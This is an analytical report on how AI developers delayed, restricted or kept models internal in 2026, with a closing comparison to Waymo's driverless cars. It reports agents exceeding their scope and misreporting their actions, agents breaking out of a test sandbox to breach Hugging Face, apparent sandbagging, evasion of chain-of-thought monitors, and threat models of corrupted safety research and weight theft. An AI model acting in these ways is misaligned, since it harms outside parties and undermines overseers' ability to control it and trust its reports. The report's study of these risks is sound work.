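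On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, the main safeguard is a system that sends certain high-risk requests about cybersecurity or biology to the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable 5 answer them. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the filter cautious, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model.

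The size of that side effect depends on how rare dangerous requests are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter diverts 99% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will let one dangerous request through and divert 99 dangerous ones and about 2,000 harmless ones, so about 95% of the diverted requests are harmless. Diverted requests go to another model, so users still get an answer, which is easier to tolerate than a refusal. However, a filter that sees only the request can't easily distinguish a defender from an attacker, since both may ask how to exploit the same flaw. Anthropic therefore offered the Glasswing partners and other early users an upgrade to Mythos 5, a less restricted model that the public could not use.

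Anthropic withdrew both models before the end of June because of a US Commerce Department directive that Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls "rare". Vetted defenders and the public both lost access, so neither the filter nor the vetting had prevented this. At least one government body, AISI, had regained access to Mythos 5 by July or never lost it, since it used the model in the tests in which its agents attacked real targets.

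### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Later in June, the US Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios reports that the government had never before asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. A source said that the government made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that the Commerce Secretary wanted to ensure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

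OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government had no standing procedure for such cases. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month telling several agencies to set up voluntary tests of new models, after weeks of political infighting over how strict the programme should be.

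According to Axios, the government's request was about security. It did not address the cheating that METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol, because the approved partners would get the same model.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its strongest cyber abilities, the model's most dangerous, to trusted testers. AISI's simulated attacks with the classifiers off suggest that the public version's safety depends heavily on those restrictions.

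### How selective access works

In a selective-access programme, the developer checks who applicants are and gives those it approves a model or model version that the public can't use. OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations through its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Those it accepted could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to look for bugs and to study and reverse-engineer malware. Anthropic chose its first Mythos partners itself. In June it was still working on a formal programme to decide who would get Mythos 5 and later models, and had given no date for it.

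Developers normally keep a model's weights on their own computers, even when they approve outside users, because the weights could leak. *Import AI 320* describes how Facebook lost control of its LLaMA models in early 2023, when their weights leaked online. People were soon running two of the models on a laptop, and Clark, who wrote the issue, thought this was more or less "game over" for anyone hoping to control such models.

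Identifying users also discourages misuse. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, first offered its tool to anyone and found that free, anonymous accounts were producing malicious recordings. It then introduced a paid tier, which left fewer users anonymous, and banned accounts it caught breaking the rules. ElevenLabs learned about the misuse by releasing the tool first. That approach would be much harder to defend for a model that can break into operating systems.

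Restricting access protects less as more organisations join a programme. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of an attacker gaining access to the model through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then about 33% with 40 organisations and 87% with 200. The developer can revoke access once it notices, but an attacker may need only a few hours to find a valuable flaw.

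A small programme has the opposite drawback of leaving out most defenders. Security companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios calls the two companies "kingmakers" because an advantage in cybersecurity, which used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on their approval. Cost is another barrier. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview's early users up to $100 million in usage credits but planned to charge them five times the price of Opus afterwards, according to Mint. The programme did provide some help for people who maintain free software, through $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

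Governments can object as well. Intelligence agencies collect undiscovered flaws to use against adversaries, and Mint notes that Glasswing could make many of those flaws useless by getting them fixed. Altman, by contrast, objected to making access to a new model depend on the government's approval, at least as a permanent arrangement.

Selective access can give defenders only a short head start. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. Less than three months later, the government considered GPT-5.6 Sol to be in that class. Graham also said that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" of flaws. If it found 20,000, software makers would have had to fix more than 300 a day to finish in the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. They could start with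 the worst flaws, and Fable 5's filter should have given them more time, but nobody could have expected them to fix them all.

### What ended the delays

| Model | Main fear | Who had it first | Length of delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Research partners, while the public had smaller versions | 9 months | Copies by others and little sign of misuse |
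| LaMDA | Wrong answers that would harm Google's reputation | Google's staff | About 21 months | ChatGPT's success |
| Mythos Preview | Hacking | More than 40 organisations, later over 200 | 9 weeks, until Fable 5 | A filter on the public version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | Partners approved by the US government | A couple of weeks, on Altman's plan | Tests and approval by the government, on the same plan |
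| GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Hacking | A small group of trusted testers | No stated end | Still restricted after the September release |

None of these delays ended because the developer had shown that its model would behave reliably. The case for trusting GPT-2 was the strongest, since OpenAI had published smaller versions, looked for misuse and found little. But that evidence concerned users' behavior rather than the model's, and it came mostly from weaker versions. By the time OpenAI had collected it, a copy of the full model was already public.

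Safeguards allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5. They limit what users can get from the model, so Anthropic did not first have to be able to trust every user or remove the model's ability to hack. Safeguards like these would help less with a model that exceeds its limits during ordinary tasks. A filter can detect a request to break into a bank, but a request to pay this month's invoices looks the same whether or not the model will exceed its limits while carrying it out.

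Competition ended the delay in releasing LaMDA and made GPT-2's delay pointless. Its role in the 2026 cases is harder to judge. Anthropic had two reasons to start selling a Mythos-class model soon, since it expected rivals to catch up and was considering selling shares to the public. It could also cite a new safeguard, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have waited longer without competitors.

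The gap closed more suddenly in some cases than in others. OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually, with about three months between sizes. Google waited for well over a year and then changed course in weeks, though it still began with trusted testers. Access to Mythos-class models went from about 40 organisations to more than 200 and then, a week later, to everyone. The last step was by far the largest, but the filter held back hacking, the ability Anthropic feared most, so the gap there hardly closed. The sharpest change was the withdrawal of Fable 5, which removed everyone's access at once. A government caused it, without any public failure of the kind that usually destroys trust.

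### Few cases, and the suspicion of marketing

Five cases from three companies are too few to support general rules. They also include only models that were eventually released, so estimates of delay length based on them will tend to be too short. Such estimates leave out Meena, an earlier chatbot that, according to CNBC, Google launched internally and later discontinued, and which the public never got to use. They also leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release.

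These cases are most informative about delays caused by fear of misuse. Only LaMDA was delayed mainly over reliability, and it was a chatbot whose wrong answers a person could ignore. None of the cases involves a developer holding back an agent because it acted outside its limits, fixing the problem and then releasing the same agent.

Most of the evidence about what the models could do also comes from the companies that built them, and a company can gain from calling its product dangerous. Some researchers dismissed the decision to hold back GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of the previous year. Mint observes that the company stood to benefit if people thought the new model was far better than anything before it. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned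 to make this version generally available, so "too dangerous to release" may exaggerate how much it was giving up.

There are good reasons to take the Mythos claims more seriously than the GPT-2 ones. OpenAI's 2019 warning was a forecast of what people would do with fluent text, which nobody could check at the time, whereas software makers can check whether a reported security flaw exists. Google also joined Project Glasswing although it competes with Anthropic and had little reason to help a rival advertise. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, had separately noticed that AI-written security reports, which used to be obviously wrong, had suddenly improved. His observation was about AI tools in general, so it supports the trend more than any particular claim about Mythos.

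## Case reports: models kept for internal use

A developer's staff may use a model every day even if the developer never releases it. Outsiders have to judge such a model from company reports, leaks, and any damage caused when a test goes wrong.

### Anthropic's Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks its models had posed since February. The report described an unreleased model called "Model 2". Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April.

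Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. It did not say that it was withholding the model because it was dangerous. A company might withhold such a model because it costs too much to run, or because a better one is nearly ready. Model 2 therefore shows that staff can have a stronger model than customers do, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic withheld it out of distrust.

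In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that these tests had saturated, meaning that models had reached the top of the scale. If one model scores 98% and the next scores 99%, the test can't show whether the second is slightly better or far more capable. Staff who use both models all day will have an opinion, but opinions are harder to compare between reports than test scores.

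Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. This makes sense because agents inside Anthropic can work on its code, its security and the training of later models, while a customer's agent normally can't reach any of these. If so, keeping a model internal would remove only the smaller part of this risk.

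According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The post also relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's proposals for AI law, that the company had supplemented its safety policy with a weaker compliance framework that places no binding rules on internal deployment.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies it as a variant of an internal Model 3. By then Anthropic also had a Model 4, and METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version on sale. Even so, Mowshowitz considers the internal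 and released models reasonably close in capability. In November, the public seems to have been about one version behind Anthropic's staff.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI gave clearer reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement in which Jain said the model failed to stay within scope and fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. Misreporting makes the scope failures more dangerous because a clerk, for example, can reverse an unauthorised payment only after learning that the model made it.

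Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose a model runs into an obstacle in each of 100 batches of invoices, such as a supplier record it can't open. In 60 of them, it has a permitted solution, such as asking the clerk for the record. In the other 40, it can finish only by using somebody else's password.

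| How often the model keeps trying | Batches finished properly | Batches finished by breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, whatever the obstacle | 54 | 36 |
| 50% of the time, whatever the obstacle | 30 | 20 |
| 90% when a permitted solution exists, 5% when none does | 54 | 2 |

Making the model give up more often reduces both kinds of result by the same proportion. The trade-off eases only when the model learns to tell the two situations apart, which depends more on judgement than on effort. CBS News, Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, give no rates for either fault, so nobody can compare the model with a standard such as the invoice firm's 0.44%.

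OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that both were available the same day to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, and to developers through the API. Astra costs developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10. Six days later, OpenAI began adding a version of Sol to ordinary ChatGPT conversations on its paid plans, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

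The main restriction again concerns misuse. The released versions refuse many cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI planned to relax this only for a small group that it approves separately. Mowshowitz quotes this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests and safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra did not begin a general policy of keeping stronger models for internal use.

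It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the faults Jain named. The comparisons Mowshowitz quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, not with the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work. Since GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, matching GPT-6 Astra may count as a fix. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, which resembles Jain's complaint about communication. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

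Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. He suspects that the model may have recognised OpenAI's biology tests and underperformed, because OpenAI found little progress while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The two sets of tests may instead have measured different skills, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

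### Mathematics by unreleased models

Both companies have used unreleased models for mathematics, which requires very little trust in the models. For more than a year, OpenAI tested its models on open problems. The models began to produce major results after an upgrade to a stronger underlying model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that former mathematicians on the staff watched answers to questions they had long thought about appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

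In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. People must check those results themselves. If 300 manuscripts had no Lean proof and a specialist needed two weeks for each, one person would need about eleven and a half years to check them all.

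The independent evidence for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still a statement, attributed to the Lean and Mathlib communities, that they had verified it. Mowshowitz was more reserved, calling it a "claimed" Lean proof, and Mills wrote only that a mathematician had used the model to present one. The available evidence for most of OpenAI's results shows that outsiders could check them but includes no report that they have.

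Checking an answer also does not show what a model did to get it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working on a computer-scored evaluation too.

### What happened outside the test environment

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

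Other cases from 2026 also came from training and testing, before any customer was involved.

| When | Developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From April, disclosed in July | Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests |
| July | OpenAI | Agents breached Hugging Face |
| Disclosed in September | OpenAI | Models accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies |
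| Reported in September | OpenAI | An experimental model accessed an Australian health system database |
| 20 September | OpenAI | An agent that should have been offline during training used a public chatbot |

These outcomes differ greatly in seriousness. CBS News notes that the information on the government websites was public, and using a chatbot harms nobody by itself. In each case, though, the models reached systems that the developers had not meant them to reach. Rai reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its newer models' past actions and said it might uncover further incidents.

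The last case involved a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run, according to Mint. An agent can do a great deal in that time, so a monitor that only alerts people offers much less protection than one that blocks an action before it takes effect.

Monitoring can also fail unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is. Mowshowitz writes that the report also lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

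A model that never left the company's computers could still do harm there. The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 system card describe two ways. The model could corrupt research the company later relies on, for example by altering the results of a safety test, or it could get hold of passwords or model weights and run without permission. Corrupted research would be hard to notice, because a false test result can look like ordinary work. If a false result got past the automatic checks and the human reviewers, the company might release a dangerous model, believing it had passed the test.

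### The pauses that followed

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning intended for its public models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. After the September incident, it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes this as a brief pause that had ended only recently, and OpenAI had cut off the models' internet access by the time it ended. The pause began around 25 September and was over when the article appeared on 17 November, so it lasted less than eight weeks.

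A working block on internet access doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, but a model that trains offline can't practise research on the live web.

Anthropic stopped some of its cybersecurity tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that most of this training later resumed under a new classifier. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or an improved classifier was ready.

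Anthropic adjusted the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Training against a model's chain of thought carries the same danger of rewarding evasion. Anthropic was also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The danger of keeping a model internal therefore comes partly from the people who work with it.

### What employees told Axios

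The debate that Mills reported on 24 November followed these incidents. Some insiders thought researchers would find a way to control the most advanced models, but those who wanted to stop training new ones were not convinced. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

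An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and pointed to a delay in training a recent one. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the companies had much stronger models in reserve.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the whole debate. But she does not identify the models or give test results to support the claim that they are "far more powerful" than the public ones. It is also unclear how many of the sources favoured internal-only use, how many wanted to end training, or how many worked at each company. Worried people may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

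Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own measurements show a gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model, but he judged Anthropic's internal and released models to be reasonably close. Both companies had released new models that month. The reported fears may therefore apply mainly to the next generation of models, or the employees who hold them may be losing the argument.

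Mills mentions a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders products built with them, for instance in science or mathematics. This would work best where customers can check the product, as with a formal proof. It would not protect anyone from accidents inside the company.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he presented an essay published on 30 November as the second part of that call.

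In the new essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

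Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei wants legislation based on five principles:

- Companies must assess the risks before they train a frontier model or deploy it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties must test models, and regulators may block a release, internal deployment or training.
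- Independent evaluators must be able to work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- The law must limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable ones.
- It must include ways to control the pace of development.

Under the first two, keeping a model internal would no longer be a way to avoid scrutiny.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

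How much research a company loses under such a rule depends on how much better the new model is, because the company can keep using the old one. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 1.9 times as fast. Waiting 14 days then loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of unaided research, and waiting 90 days loses 18. If the new model made research 3 times as fast, the same waits would lose about 18 and 117 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is much better than the old one, which is also when staff know least about how the new model will behave.

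An article on techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. In a filing of 26 October, before its shares went on sale on 19 November, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month. In the article's view, Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but the products it needed to sell that quarter arrived on time.

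In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz disagrees more deeply with Amodei, who holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, although never zero. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems. But if later systems have problems that careful work can't fix, he argues, a company that sets a good example while racing to build those systems may still be making matters worse.

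### Pachocki's limit on training

Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit in November. Developers would agree on a level of capability and promise not to train beyond it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" in advance, for example as having a working successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

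Pachocki would use perplexity, along with other measurements, to decide where the limit lies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test document, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

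OpenAI's post gives figures for several models, measured on the company's own code. The probabilities below are calculated from those figures, assuming the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Make productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
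| The model behind the mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The improvements look small next to the changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which figure. He therefore wants a limit on perplexity as well as tests for particular dangers. Developers can test only for abilities they have thought of, and he expects new ones to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested and trained. He thinks AI might produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics, and that progress in alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

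#### Comparing laboratories

Perplexity per token can't serve as the measure for a common training limit, because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit.

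Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with −ln(p) adding up to 1,000 over the whole text for each. If the first model splits the document into 1,250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second splits it into 1,600, its log-perplexity is about 0.63, and it appears to have passed the danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was not difficult and that they had not yet made a specific proposal.

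The choice of test document is harder to agree on. A model trained on more code will do better on code, whatever its general ability. OpenAI is unlikely to give its private code to competitors, but if the laboratories used a public text, some might already have trained on it. Even OpenAI's series may not be consistent, because OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but can't rule out.

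#### Gains after pretraining

The more serious objection, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that perplexity leaves out everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. For example, training a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without improving its perplexity.

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, that limit would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model stays within its scope. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can teach a model to game its rewards, so a company could make a model less reliable without moving closer to the limit.

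In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that a developer could cheat by making its model slightly worse at predicting the test text while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Stein-Perlman also worries that a limit on finished models would not stop research. Better algorithms would accumulate while the limit was in force, and a country that stole them could overtake the companies that had kept to the agreement. He would prefer to cap computing power or require delays before deployment.

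He also doubts that anyone could produce strong evidence that resuming was safe. Pachocki's plan depends on reaching a milestone in monitoring, and if researchers never reached it, the developers would have to either halt permanently or break their promise. Davidmanheim is more willing to risk a permanent halt, since he thinks all training should stop until the rules exist.

Even critics welcomed the published figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. A colleague considered it a much better measure than computing power alone, because laboratories are learning to get more from the same hardware. Mowshowitz wants other companies to publish their own figures, since the trend across one company's models is informative even if its figures can't be compared with a rival's.

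### Doubts about the alarm

Several prominent people think warnings like these go too far. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called talk of human extinction "doomsday narratives" in an interview with CBS News. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, said caution was warranted but the warnings were "becoming a panic". He said the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Trump has called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and emphasises AI's economic benefits.

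Huang and Trump are disputing a prediction about extinction, and the incidents of 2026 don't prove it. But a developer doesn't need to believe that prediction to hold back a model that exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would be good even if the worst possible result were a few thousand misdirected payments. Huang's company would also lose chip sales in a slowdown, just as the developers may profit from the belief that their models are extraordinarily powerful.

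Sacks's position fits GPT-6.1 Astra well, because OpenAI found the fault and acted without being forced to. It fits the Hugging Face breach badly, because the breach harmed another company and OpenAI took days to learn that its agents were involved. A developer can manage a risk to itself by weighing its own losses, but it has less reason to consider the losses of others.

Opponents of a slowdown also argue that it would let China overtake the United States. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of it. Pachocki's limit could use up all of it if Chinese developers did not join and the monitoring milestone took more than a year to reach. Anthropic's delay differs because the company is spending much of it protecting its model weights, and the theft of its best model's weights would erase the lead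 over the thief within a day.

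## Historical comparison: machines that worked before people trusted them

Driverless cars, lifts and airliners could each do much of their job years before people let them work alone. Their histories are longer than those of the AI cases of 2026, which are too recent to show how a long gap between capability and trust ends.

### Waymo's eleven years to a public service

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes three rides that Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, took as the company gradually removed its precautions. In 2012 he had a test driver and a police escort, in 2014 he rode around a closed car park, and in 2015 he travelled alone on public roads.

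The car could therefore manage at least one real journey by itself in 2015, but the public waited another five years for a driverless service. By November 2017, about 100 minivans were driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, without a test driver at the wheel (Korosec, 2017, *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*). When Waymo launched its ride-hailing app late in 2018, it put a safety driver in every car (New Atlas). A few hundred selected customers began riding without one in the summer of 2019. They had to agree not to discuss it publicly (Bloomberg News, 2020, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*). On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened the driverless service to everyone in its Phoenix area (Waymo, 2020).

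A few successful rides could not show how often the cars would make a rare, dangerous mistake. Regulators also allowed the cars into service without statistical proof of how rare such mistakes were. California DMV rules require most manufacturers to drive 50,000 test miles on public roads before they apply to run a public service. If nobody dies in that distance, the 3/n rule shows only that the death rate is probably below about one per 17,000 miles, while the US rate is about one per 90 million. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence and on the state's power to revoke the permit.

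### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Once the cars were carrying passengers, evidence accumulated much faster. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
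| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file, and includes those that were not its fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day. The human rates include drunk and tired drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

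Two features of the data favour Waymo. First, Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the difference 74%. Second, driverless cars are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of the driverless cars in comparable crashes had nobody inside. Somebody was hurt in 14% of the crashes with an empty car and in 44% of those with an occupied one. If every car had carried a passenger, injury crashes might have been about 56% more common, although cars with passengers may also drive different routes at different times. Adjusting for both features would cut the 82% difference to roughly 59%. Waymo would still be well ahead, and this adjustment is too harsh because many human crashes do go unreported.

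The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, removed duplicate reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

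IIHS still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies do not publish. Operators also write the crash descriptions. When Jang had an AI model read them, the model recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the position of the damage showed that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that companies report their data inconsistently, so there is no common standard for judging their safety claims.

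It is still hard to tell whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's suggestion that it was already saving lives. He calculated that at 50,000 rides a week, Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. At ten times as many rides, it would cover the same distance in about two years. By June 2026 Waymo had almost covered the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's table also combines deaths with serious injuries, and there were about three such crashes. A fleet with the average American death rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so one death more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

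### Fast growth and the freeway ban

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which projected a million by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports 500,000 a week in March 2026, across ten cities. Growth had slowed from fivefold a year to about twofold.

Waymo's remote staff still help its cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September in which they assisted a car, or about four for every 100 rides. A small team can therefore support a large fleet, much as a clerk might deal only with the invoices that a model flags. This works when a car that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for help, but it doesn't address cars that make a mistake and keep driving.

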